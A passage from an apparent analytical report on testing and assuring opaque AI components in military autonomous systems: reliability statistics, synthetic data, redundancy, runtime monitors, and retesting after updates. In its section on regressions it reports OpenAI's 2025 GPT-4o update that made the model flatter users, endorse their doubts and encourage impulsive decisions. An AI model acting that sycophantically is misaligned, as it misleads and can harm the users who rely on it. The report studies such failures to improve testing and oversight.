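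The best detector achieved an average precision of just under 30 per cent. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct, so the figure is not the share of objects found. Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs improved the detectors' results from the air but worsened their results from the ground.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is still crucial. That is plausible, but they used the military footage only for testing and had no detector trained on similar scenes for comparison. *CFC26* (2026), a benchmark for counting fish in sonar recordings, explains why the comparison matters. It tests each method once with the test river included in the training data and once with the whole river left out. A method that does well only when the river is included has failed to transfer to a new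 river. If it does badly both times, the river may be difficult. Many of the military targets were small or partly hidden, so some of the poor results may be due to difficult scenes and would remain even with better training data.

### Independently collected test sets

The most direct remedy is to test on data that someone else collected, in other places and at other times. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) shows the care this takes. To evaluate models that identify African wildlife, the study used three public collections that had contributed no images to its own model's training, and excluded two that had. It then searched for copies of training images and found 7,042 possible near-duplicates, but pixel comparison followed by visual inspection ruled out all of them.

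The study also allowed for the similarity of pictures from the same camera. It calculated its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole camera sites, or whole image sequences where the sites were unknown, instead of individual pictures. The army would need to do something similar, and the formula used earlier for repeated trials with one operator shows why. Suppose it takes 5,000 new photographs, 500 on each of ten tracks, and the similarity within a track, ρ, is 0.05. The photographs are equivalent to 5,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05), or about 193, independent ones. With 50 on each of 100 tracks, they are equivalent to about 1,450. Travelling to more tracks is expensive, but it improves the test far more than taking extra pictures on the same ones.

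An independent test set also loses its value if developers use it to improve the component. Each time they adjust the component and keep the version with the better score, they fit it a little more closely to those photographs. Government testers can prevent this by withholding their photographs from the supplier, but they still can't photograph tracks in territory that the enemy holds.

### Synthetic data and domain randomisation

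Developers can generate synthetic images of places and objects they cannot photograph. The Department of Defense warns that a model trained on synthetic data will work correctly in the real world only if those data share the relevant correlations with real data, and that developers typically don't know in advance which correlations will matter. It suggests comparing the main ways in which the two datasets vary. A large difference indicates a flaw in the synthetic data, but close agreement is only weak evidence that the data are sound. A stop sign may occupy 1 per cent of an image, so an error in its colour would barely affect the comparison, even though the model might rely on that colour.

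Domain randomisation is meant to reduce the effect of such errors. A program randomly varies features of the simulated scenes, such as lighting, terrain and sensor noise, so that the component cannot rely on any one version of them. For example, if stop signs appeared in every colour, the colour rule would no longer work in training.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), working at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained 50 networks to tell ten types of target apart in simulated radar images. The networks differed only in their starting values. On real radar images, their accuracy ranged from 11 to 26 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When the researchers trained networks on the same simulated images with heavy random noise added, accuracy on the real images rose to between 73 and 92 per cent.

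This is strong evidence that randomisation can help, but Rainey and colleagues still needed real data to choose the amount of noise. They tried different levels and measured accuracy on the real images, so the reported accuracy is probably somewhat optimistic. The best level was much higher than earlier researchers had found for other networks, which suggests that developers cannot simply copy a setting from one component to another. Underspecification also remained, since the worst network still made more than three times as many errors as the best.

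Randomisation also works only on the features that developers decide to vary. The Department of Defense notes that developers need expert knowledge to set realistic ranges and that a poor choice can bias the results. If developers vary the weather but always draw rocks with sharp edges, the component may learn to recognise rocks by their sharp edges.

Another possible safeguard is software that flags images unlike the training data. Rainey and colleagues tried this with four of their networks. The software flagged 48 to 92 per cent of the simulated images without noise, although the networks classified these well. It flagged only 16 to 32 per cent of the real images, which the networks classified less well. The software measured how unfamiliar an image was, which in this experiment poorly predicted whether the network would misclassify it.

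### Data about an adversary

An army that lacks photographs of snow can take them in winter, but it cannot collect data on how an enemy will behave in a future war. The Department points out that adversaries also conceal their plans and tactics and mislead American observers. Much of the available data may therefore show what an adversary was willing to reveal. Even genuine images tend to come from a few viewpoints. Defense One reports that armed forces may have many overhead images of a target and very few from any other angle.

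Reweighting does not solve this problem, because the enemy can choose the conditions. An enemy who learns that the component is weak at night can place obstacles only after dark, and the component's accuracy on those obstacles will be about 70 per cent instead of 85. Against such an enemy, the army should plan for the component's accuracy in its worst condition, which the test set may not contain.

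The army can film its own soldiers playing the enemy. These recordings would show obstacles that no photographer had thought to include, but they would still represent the army's own idea of how the enemy fights.

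## Heavy reliance on the component

Even a component with good training data makes some errors, and the harm they do depends on the rest of the system. The fifth condition on the Department of Defense's list is heavy reliance on the component, which means that the system usually fails when the component does. The supply vehicle relies heavily on its camera component if nothing else on board can detect a rock. A second sensor would reduce that reliance, but the camera component would still make the same errors. The more the system relies on the component, the rarer those errors have to be, and the more testing it takes to show that they are rare enough.

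### What a stricter limit costs

Let r be the probability that the system fails when the component fails. If the component fails on a share p of its decisions, the system fails on a share p × r. To keep system failures below a limit L, the component's own failure rate must stay below L / r. A failure-free test takes about 3 divided by the permitted failure rate, so the number of trials is

n ≈ 3r / L.

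A limit ten times stricter therefore needs a test ten times as long.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the army starts carrying wounded soldiers in the vehicle and wants fewer than 1 in 100,000 decisions to end in a failure of the whole system. If nothing can correct the camera component's errors, r is 1 and the component needs 299,572 trials without a failure. If the army counts only one decision per trip, to keep the trials independent, a single vehicle making two trips a day would need 410 years to complete them, and a hundred vehicles would need about four years.

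Suppose the army adds a fallback, a laser sensor that stops the vehicle when something solid is ahead, and it catches 99 per cent of the camera component's failures, whatever caused them. The component can then be allowed to fail once in 1,000 decisions, which takes 2,995 trials to show. The fallback can be allowed to miss 1 failure in 100, which takes 299 trials. Together, the two tests need about a ninetieth as many trials as the original test.

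Each test has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing a part whose failure rate exceeds its limit. These chances can add up to 10 per cent, so the army has at least 90 per cent confidence that both claims are true. It can be more confident of the claim that matters, that the product of the two failure rates is below 1 in 100,000. If both parts were exactly at their limits, the chance of both passing would be only 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. Any other pair of rates with the same product has a smaller chance of passing, because the worse part's chance falls by a larger factor than the better part's rises. About 1,500 trials of the component and 150 of the fallback would be enough for 95 per cent confidence in the combined claim alone.

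As in the recovery tests, the army would have to stage the failures that the fallback is supposed to catch, because collecting 299 natural ones would take about 299,000 decisions. Staged failures may be easier to catch than natural ones.

### Ultra-high reliability

A limit of 1 in 100,000 is lenient by aviation standards. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours for civil airliners, although it excluded software faults. They do not consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that only just met the requirement would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

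Testing cannot confirm a failure rate that low. Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, testers would wait 114 years on average to see a single failure.

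Repairing each fault as it appears makes a program more reliable, but progress slows. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each one that remains is rarer and takes longer to find. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each produced an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as its developers removed faults. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

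Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in terms of belief. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the odds of another 1,000 are even, but the chance of another million is about 1 in 1,000. Even odds of another billion would require first observing a billion hours without failure.

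Systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Cheap computing has since made fast tests easier to run, but a camera component makes many decisions a minute, and running it faster than real time requires recorded or simulated scenes. The army would then have to show that the simulator was accurate to the same one-in-a-billion standard.

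Extremely reliable systems can exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year; operators learned this from using very many copies. To justify such a claim before use, engineers need evidence besides tests. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, point out that the US military deploys systems containing explosives after analysts have estimated the chance of a catastrophe to be below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. No feasible test could confirm those estimates, so they rest on knowledge of how the devices work, which engineers lack for an opaque component.

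### What driverless fleets have settled

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. The American road death rate in 2013 was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no more deadly. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, so test driving could not show this before the cars went on sale.

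Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered almost that distance, mostly while in service. The company, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American cities up to the end of June 2026. It gives the results as percentages and as numbers of crashes avoided, compared with human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the table are calculated from those two figures, except for the expected number of deaths, which uses the national rate for 2013.

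| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82% |
| Crashes in which an airbag inflated | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Deaths alone | about 3 | no separate comparison | not settled |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but it is so far below the human benchmark of 58 that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85 and 99 per cent if the benchmark is right.

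Deaths are different because human drivers would have caused so few over this distance. Even if no one had died, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a 5.2 per cent chance of causing no deaths. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The fleet added 50 million miles in its latest quarter, so it could pass 435 million within a year. A national death rate that includes rural roads would still be a poor benchmark for city taxis.

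Researchers outside Waymo have checked the injury figures on a smaller scale. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years, and Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, counting all crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

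Crash rates relative to human drivers vary widely between cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample was small. A city considering driverless taxis for the first time therefore can't assume it will see the average reduction.

The human benchmark is also an estimate, because drivers do not report every minor injury. Clubic describes a 32 per cent correction that Waymo makes for this. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. This objection matters when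 comparing the driving software with an attentive person in a modern car, but less when a city is deciding whether the taxis will injure fewer people than current traffic does.

For this fleet in these cities, the data are clear on injuries, including serious ones, but not yet on deaths. They do not extend to other companies, because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and its competitors are not required to publish theirs. They also do not show how reliable any single component is. If the software that interprets camera images misses a cyclist but another sensor detects her, no crash occurs and the error does not appear in the statistics. The miles were driven with several versions of the software, so a buyer would need a reason to apply the results to the current one.

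### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers who cannot drive 271 million miles may have other grounds for confidence, such as a careful development process. Littlewood and Strigini show that a short test supports a claim of very high reliability only if the assessor already strongly believed the claim. Ordinary Bayesian inference also requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify such detail.

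Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and others developed later, requires much less. An assessor might say only, "I am 90 per cent sure that this component fails at most once in a million decisions." Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test.

For a failure-free test, that worst case is easy to find. It puts the whole 90 per cent on a failure rate of exactly 1 in a million, the least favourable rate the statement allows. It puts the other 10 per cent just above the army's limit of 1 in 100,000, where the component would be unacceptable but as likely as possible to pass. If θ is the initial confidence, ε the failure rate in the assessor's statement and p the limit, the confidence after n trials without a failure is at least

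θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With a prior belief θ of 0.9, this method reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 83,000 trials, compared with 299,572 for the ordinary test. With θ at 0.5, it takes about 327,000, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the number of trials needed.

The saving depends on where the 90 per cent comes from, and one source might be the supplier's record. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula in which n successes in n attempts, starting from no opinion, give a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. Eight successful components would give 90 per cent. But the army would need to know that each of the eight had failed at most once in a million decisions, and that the new one was similar to them in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a good measure of similarity, even for conventional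 software.

A failure during the test can also reduce confidence much more than in ordinary statistics. The assessor's 90 per cent confidence might have rested entirely on the belief that the component never fails, which a single failure disproves. Unless the assessor can also justify a minimum failure rate above zero, the guaranteed confidence then falls to zero.

### Components that fail together

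The fallback shortened the army's test because the fallback's failures were independent of the component's. Designers of critical software have long hoped to get the same benefit from redundancy, by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each fail with probability p on an input, the vote is wrong when at least two fail together. Butler and Finelli put the probability of a wrong vote at about 3p² if the failures are independent, so a p of 1 in a million gives 3 in a trillion.

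Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in a 1986 experiment. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, according to Butler and Finelli. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on fewer than 200 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, and other researchers later confirmed the result.

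The versions could fail together even though their authors had not copied from one another. Some inputs are simply harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, so a failure by one version is a sign that the input is difficult and that another version may fail too. The supply vehicle shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1 per cent of decisions happen in fog. The camera component gets 5 per cent of those wrong and 0.05 per cent of the rest, for an average of about 1 in 1,000. The army adds a second component from another supplier with the same error rates, and the vehicle fails only if both are wrong. Multiplying the averages predicts one joint failure in a million decisions. But even if the errors are independent within each kind of weather, the true rate is

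0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025,

or about 1 in 40,000. In general, the probability that two such components fail together is the square of their average failure rate plus the variance of that rate across inputs. The second component is still worth having, because it makes the vehicle about 40 times more reliable. The army would be wrong only to count on a factor of 1,000. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, likewise find clear evidence that diverse versions give some increase in reliability over a single one.

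Tests rarely reveal dependence between versions in systems that are already very reliable. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour, so two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the versions instead failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for a century and most likely see no joint failure. They might conclude that the versions were independent and greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

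Learned components can also fail together because developers often train them on similar data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Struber and colleagues similarly found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as their abilities improved.

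Both studies are about language models, so they give no figure for cameras, but they count against the assumption that buying from two suppliers is enough. They also suggest that a vote can fail without warning, since a system that compares answers cannot detect an error that all the answers share. A laser sensor is a more promising addition to the camera component than a second camera because darkness does not affect it, although fog affects both types of sensor.

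Reliance on a component is most extreme when many machines use identical copies of it. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If the army sends 20 supply vehicles along a track with an obstacle the camera component cannot recognise, all 20 may hit it. The army could lose a whole convoy in a day, even though the failure rate per decision would be unchanged.

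### Runtime assurance

A fallback does not have to do the component's whole job. In runtime assurance, engineers leave the black-box component in control and add a simpler monitor that overrides it when the system is about to become unsafe. They can check the monitor by conventional means. The Department of Defense lists runtime assurance among its remedies for black-box components and says the method can work with any algorithm that fits the interface, however complex.

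On the supply vehicle, the monitor would measure the speed and use the laser sensor to find the distance to the nearest solid object ahead. It would not need to know whether the object was a rock or a sheep. The engineers then have to define a boundary, the last point at which the vehicle can still stop in time. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and brakes that slow the vehicle by 4 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is

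10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 17.5 metres.

The engineers might set the boundary at 20 metres to leave a margin. When an object comes closer than that, a switch disconnects the planner from the controls and the monitor applies the brakes, because stopping is the safe action. The vehicle then stays still until an operator releases it.

The camera component can now miss a rock without causing a collision, provided that each of these parts works. But the inputs to the calculation may be wrong. On wet mud the brakes might slow the vehicle only half as quickly, and it would need 30 metres to stop. With the boundary at 20 metres, it would hit the rock at about 23 kilometres an hour. A boundary at 35 metres would prevent that but would also stop the vehicle for objects on bends that it was about to steer around. Even one unnecessary stop per 1,000 decisions would interrupt about one trip in twenty.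 The Department says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge, and that the monitor also needs verification and uses computing power.

Stopping may also be the wrong action. A vehicle that stops for a rock while under fire becomes easier to hit, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Engineers need a safe action that works from every state in which the monitor might take over.

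The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in F-16 fighters since 2014, although it overrides a pilot rather than a black-box component. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

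This is good evidence that a monitor can take over from an unreliable controller in real flight, but the F-16 is a favourable case. Engineers know from aerodynamics how the aircraft will respond to the manoeuvre, and the terrain is mapped and does not move. The supply vehicle has to avoid people and animals, which move, and ditches, which a sensor designed to detect solid objects may miss. The F-16 system also protects only against hitting the ground. It cannot prevent a pilot from attacking the wrong building, because height, speed and terrain do not distinguish the right building from the wrong one.

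## Rapidly changing inputs, tasks and requirements

The last condition on the Department of Defense's list is rapid change in a component's inputs, scenarios, tasks or desired outputs. Evidence about the F-16's collision-avoidance system can hold for years because the system works from a map of fixed terrain, but evidence about the supply vehicle goes out of date much faster. The guidebook treats changes to the component itself separately, but they cause the same difficulty, because a test result applies only to the version and conditions tested.

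| What changes | Example for the supply vehicle | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The enemy starts hiding obstacles under camouflage nets | The overall failure rate, because the mix of situations is different | Results for each kind of situation that still occurs |
| Task | The vehicle has to follow a convoy instead of driving alone | Results for whole trips | Results for parts of the task that stay the same, such as recognising rocks |
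| Desired output | The army wants the vehicle to drive over small branches instead of stopping | The verdicts on past trials | The recordings of those trials |
| Component | The supplier retrains the camera component | Every result from the old version | The test cases and the rules for scoring them |

A new standard for outputs is usually the easiest change to handle. If the army kept full recordings of its trials, an officer can review them and count each stop for a branch as a failure, but if it kept only a list of passes, it has to repeat the trials. But a vehicle that fails the new standard will need retraining, which changes the component as well.

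### Changes outside the component

The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS. It was designed for a low-intensity conflict, but commanders now need it in a major war, where the enemy blocks the signal. The task is the same, but the aircraft has lost an important input. Test results for recognising vehicles in images may still apply, but those for navigation do not. It is harder to tell which other functions use the aircraft's position. Engineers can search readable code for them, although one developer whose program stopped working near a GPS jammer had been sure that it did not use GPS. With an opaque component, testers would have to jam the signal and check every function.

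Users can change a system's task. The GBU-12 is a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, and aircrews later developed techniques for using it against moving vehicles. The original tests could not show that this would work, but the crews knew that the bomb steers towards a spot of laser light, so they could reason about what would happen if the spot moved. An autonomous system has no crew in continuous control to invent such techniques, so the Department of Defense expects that testers will have to prove it in new roles. Without their evidence, commanders may use the system where it does not work, or fail to use it where it would work.

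An enemy who exploits a weakness can quickly raise the failure rate. Suppose the camera component misses one in five obstacles under camouflage nets (an illustrative figure). When such obstacles appear in 1 in 10,000 decisions, they add 1 in 50,000 to the component's error rate. If the enemy uses more nets, so that these obstacles appear in 1 in 100 decisions, they add 1 in 500, twice the army's limit.

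Ukraine's defence against ballistic missiles seems to have lost much of its effect within a month in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that October that Ukraine had intercepted 37 per cent of Russian ballistic missiles in August but only 6 per cent in September, although Russia had launched fewer. Officials said Russia had probably modified its missiles to dive steeply or swerve near the end of their flight, which made them harder for American-made Patriot batteries to hit. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had already described such manoeuvres that summer. Shortages of interceptors or a different choice of targets could explain part of the fall, and Patriot is not a learned black box. Still, a test result from August would have been a poor guide to performance in September, and a defender who needed a year to approve new software could not have updated it in time.

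### What has to be tested again

If the army fits new brakes to the supply vehicle, its engineers know what to retest, because the brakes will change the stopping distance and the safety boundary calculated from it, but not the camera component's ability to recognise a rock. Similarly, when readable software changes, engineers trace which functions use the altered code and repeat only the tests that concern those functions.

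They cannot do this after retraining the camera component. The supplier may have added 5,000 photographs of snow to improve its performance in winter, but training adjusts parameters that the component also uses for dry tracks. The component might now mistake pale sand for snow. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google called this the principle that "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). This is an exaggeration, since most answers will probably stay the same, but testers cannot tell in advance which ones will change, so they cannot safely limit the retest to winter scenes. A small change to an opaque component can therefore require as much testing as a new component.

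The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, which means keeping safety-critical software separate so that testers can approve changes to the rest after a short test. On the supply vehicle, this would let the army change the delivery-scheduling software without retesting the camera component. Code isolation requires a modular design and more money at the start. It also does not divide the camera component itself, because the network stores everything it has learned together in the same parameters.

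### Regressions

An update can lower a component's error rate and still break something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. Suppose testers run the old and new versions of the camera component on the same 100,000 recorded decisions. The old version gets 100 wrong and the new one gets 60 wrong. The new version corrects 80 of the old errors but makes 40 errors that the old version did not. Testers who compare only the totals will miss those 40 new errors.

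New errors can also do more damage than old ones because the operators do not expect them. Suppose the 80 corrected errors all happened in deep shadow. The operators had learned to watch for those and caught 90 per cent of them, compared with half of any other errors. With the old version, 18 errors got past them (8 in shadow and 10 elsewhere). With the new version, 30 do. The operators are as attentive as before, unlike those in the earlier example of complacency, but they are still watching for errors in deep shadow.

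Bansal, Nushi and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). People in an online experiment made decisions with advice from an AI system and learned when it tended to be wrong. After an update that made the system more accurate but introduced unfamiliar errors, the person and the system together could do worse than before. Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. For the camera component, that is 99,860 out of 99,900, or 99.96 per cent. They also found that penalising new errors more heavily than old ones during training could make updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Current models are far more complex than the ones they tested, so the loss may be different.

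OpenAI described a much larger regression in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery, and it gave more weight to the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together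 they had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

This account comes from OpenAI itself, and its explanation of the cause was provisional. The sequence of events is still clear enough to show two weaknesses in testing updates. Regression tests detect only the losses that somebody has thought to measure, and user trials cannot detect faults that users enjoy. OpenAI promised in response to treat behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the numerical results were good.

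### Learning in use

Some components keep adjusting themselves in service without any update, which the Department of Defense calls dynamic learning. A test result describes such a component only as it was when tested. These components are not yet widespread. The department's guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then starts to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, but testers have to find out whether it was sensible and how it affects missions across brown ground.

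New learning can also erase earlier learning. A supply vehicle that adapts to dry tracks all summer may gradually lose its ability to handle snow, because the data it learns from no longer includes snow scenes. In the extreme case, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting, new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. The risk is greatest for rare and important situations, which are also the hardest to test again.

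Software agents can change even when their models' parameters stay fixed. Many agents keep notes or a database from one task to the next, and these become part of their later inputs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why test evidence can go out of date without a declared update, because an agent that retains such information is not the same test article a week later. The paper reviews 240 testing practices and identifies eight assumptions that agents weaken, including that evidence stays current.

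Engineers can avoid much of the problem by replacing continuous learning with ordinary updates, in which they freeze the component in service, train a copy on the new data, and test the copy before releasing it. For an agent, they can restore a tested set of notes before each task. Both methods give up some of the benefit of learning during use, which the Department of Defense thinks could be significant against an enemy who changes tactics quickly. Where an agent must keep its notes, testers could examine copies that have been in use for a day, a week and a month. That would show how agents typically change with use, but the results might not apply to a particular user's agent because each one collects different notes.

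### When updates outpace tests

Suppose that the army now has 250 supply vehicles and each makes two trips a day. Together they make 500 trips a day, so a test of 2,995 failure-free trips takes six days. If the army starts each test when it fields a new version, the share of time for which it has a finished test of the version in service is

1 − 6 / (days between updates),

or zero if updates come at least every six days.

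| Time between updates | Share of time with a finished test of the current version |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 80% |
| 7 days | 14% |
| 5 days | 0% |

These figures assume that every version passes, but even one with half the permitted failure rate would usually fail the test.

The army could instead hold back each version until its test is complete, but each would then enter service at least six days late, and the army would need a second fleet for testing. If updates came every five days, a test fleet of the same size could not test them all, so the army would have to skip some.

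US policy favours rapid deployment of new AI models. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that directs its digital and AI office to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that makes it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This is to be a main criterion in future purchases of models. The strategy does not require the forces to deploy every new model that quickly. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the 30 days with the 18 months that Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud.

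The 30 days must cover security approval, integration and any testing the forces want to do first. The strategy keeps testing but lists test and evaluation among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It justifies this on the grounds that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfectly aligned models. The Ukrainian figures lend this some support, because an army that keeps an outdated component also takes a risk, but they do not show that the untested replacement would be better. The strategy also gives no method for comparing the two risks, which will differ between a model that summarises reports and one that helps to choose targets.

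### Testing continuously and monitoring in use

Continuous testing is one way to keep up with these changes. A single team tests from the earliest stage of development, and automated tests run after every change, first in simulation and then with real hardware. The Department of Defense overstates the benefit when it says this ensures that changes do not introduce new issues. The supply vehicle's testers could run 100,000 recorded decisions overnight and find the 40 new errors in the example above, but only if the recordings include the situations in which those errors occur. The guidebook lists mainly practical limits. Contracts may not provide for continuous testing, the work grows with the system, and current policy does not always support it.

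Frequent testing also gives unacceptable versions more chances to pass. A version with a failure rate exactly at the army's limit passes the failure-free test one time in twenty. If a supplier submitted 52 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

The army can demand a longer test after each failed attempt, or count the earlier failures as evidence against the supplier's methods.

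Testing can continue after the system enters service. The Department of Defense calls this post-acceptance testing and expects autonomous systems to need it, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. It combines monitoring of the fielded systems with regular exercises and attacks by teams trying to make them fail. Project Agincourt, an American initiative to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, would go further by using performance in competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems the forces buy in quantity. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter in which two of the project's officials describe the goal as "a system built to adapt at scale".

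Monitoring takes longer to detect small regressions than large ones. Suppose the army's 250 vehicles normally fail on 1 in 1,000 trips, an average of five failures every ten days, and the army raises an alarm if it counts ten or more in that time. If the failure rate hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 3 per cent. If an update doubles the rate, the chance of an alarm in those ten days is only 54 per cent. Counting over 30 days, with an alarm at 23 failures, raises the chance of detecting the change to 92 per cent with about the same chance of a false alarm. However, the update would cause about 15 extra failures in that time. An update that raised the rate to 1 in 50 would cause about ten failures on its first day, enough to notice without a statistical test.

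If updates come every week, no version stays in service for 30 days, so the army may never learn that one of them doubled the failure rate. Combining the failure counts for several versions would show only that the average had risen. Like crash statistics, monitoring also misses errors that happen to cause no harm.

### Rules for retesting

A regulator can decide in advance which changes need which tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI, under a power Congress gave it in December 2022 and guidance it completed two years later. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed, tested and released, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application,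 as long as it follows the plan's procedure and the device keeps its intended use.

A plan for the camera component might allow retraining every three months on photographs from the same region. It could require each new version to pass a fixed set of tests and make no more than ten new errors on recorded decisions. Perhaps the plan's greatest advantage is that the supplier could not relax these limits after seeing the results. Carrying wounded soldiers would be a new use and would need a new approval. The plan reduces paperwork and argument, but the tests take as long as before. It is also less useful in war than in a hospital, because an army cannot list its enemy's future tactics when it applies for approval.

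The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for autonomous American weapons. The guidebook reproduces its clauses on testing and recommends their principles for other autonomous systems. Testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a system's AI with new input data. Any change made after the first operational tests must be tested enough to show that critical safety features still work, with automated tools where feasible. The directive also requires monitoring to identify when a change in the system or its surroundings calls for more tests.

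More extensive testing depends on the system's operating states, such as searching or tracking. Each new or revised state gets its own tests, as directed by the Pentagon's head of operational testing, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. These rules suit conventional software, in which a programmer adds a state deliberately. A retrained network may keep the same states but behave differently in all of them. Testers could treat every state as revised, but the directive would then require a nearly complete retest after each update.

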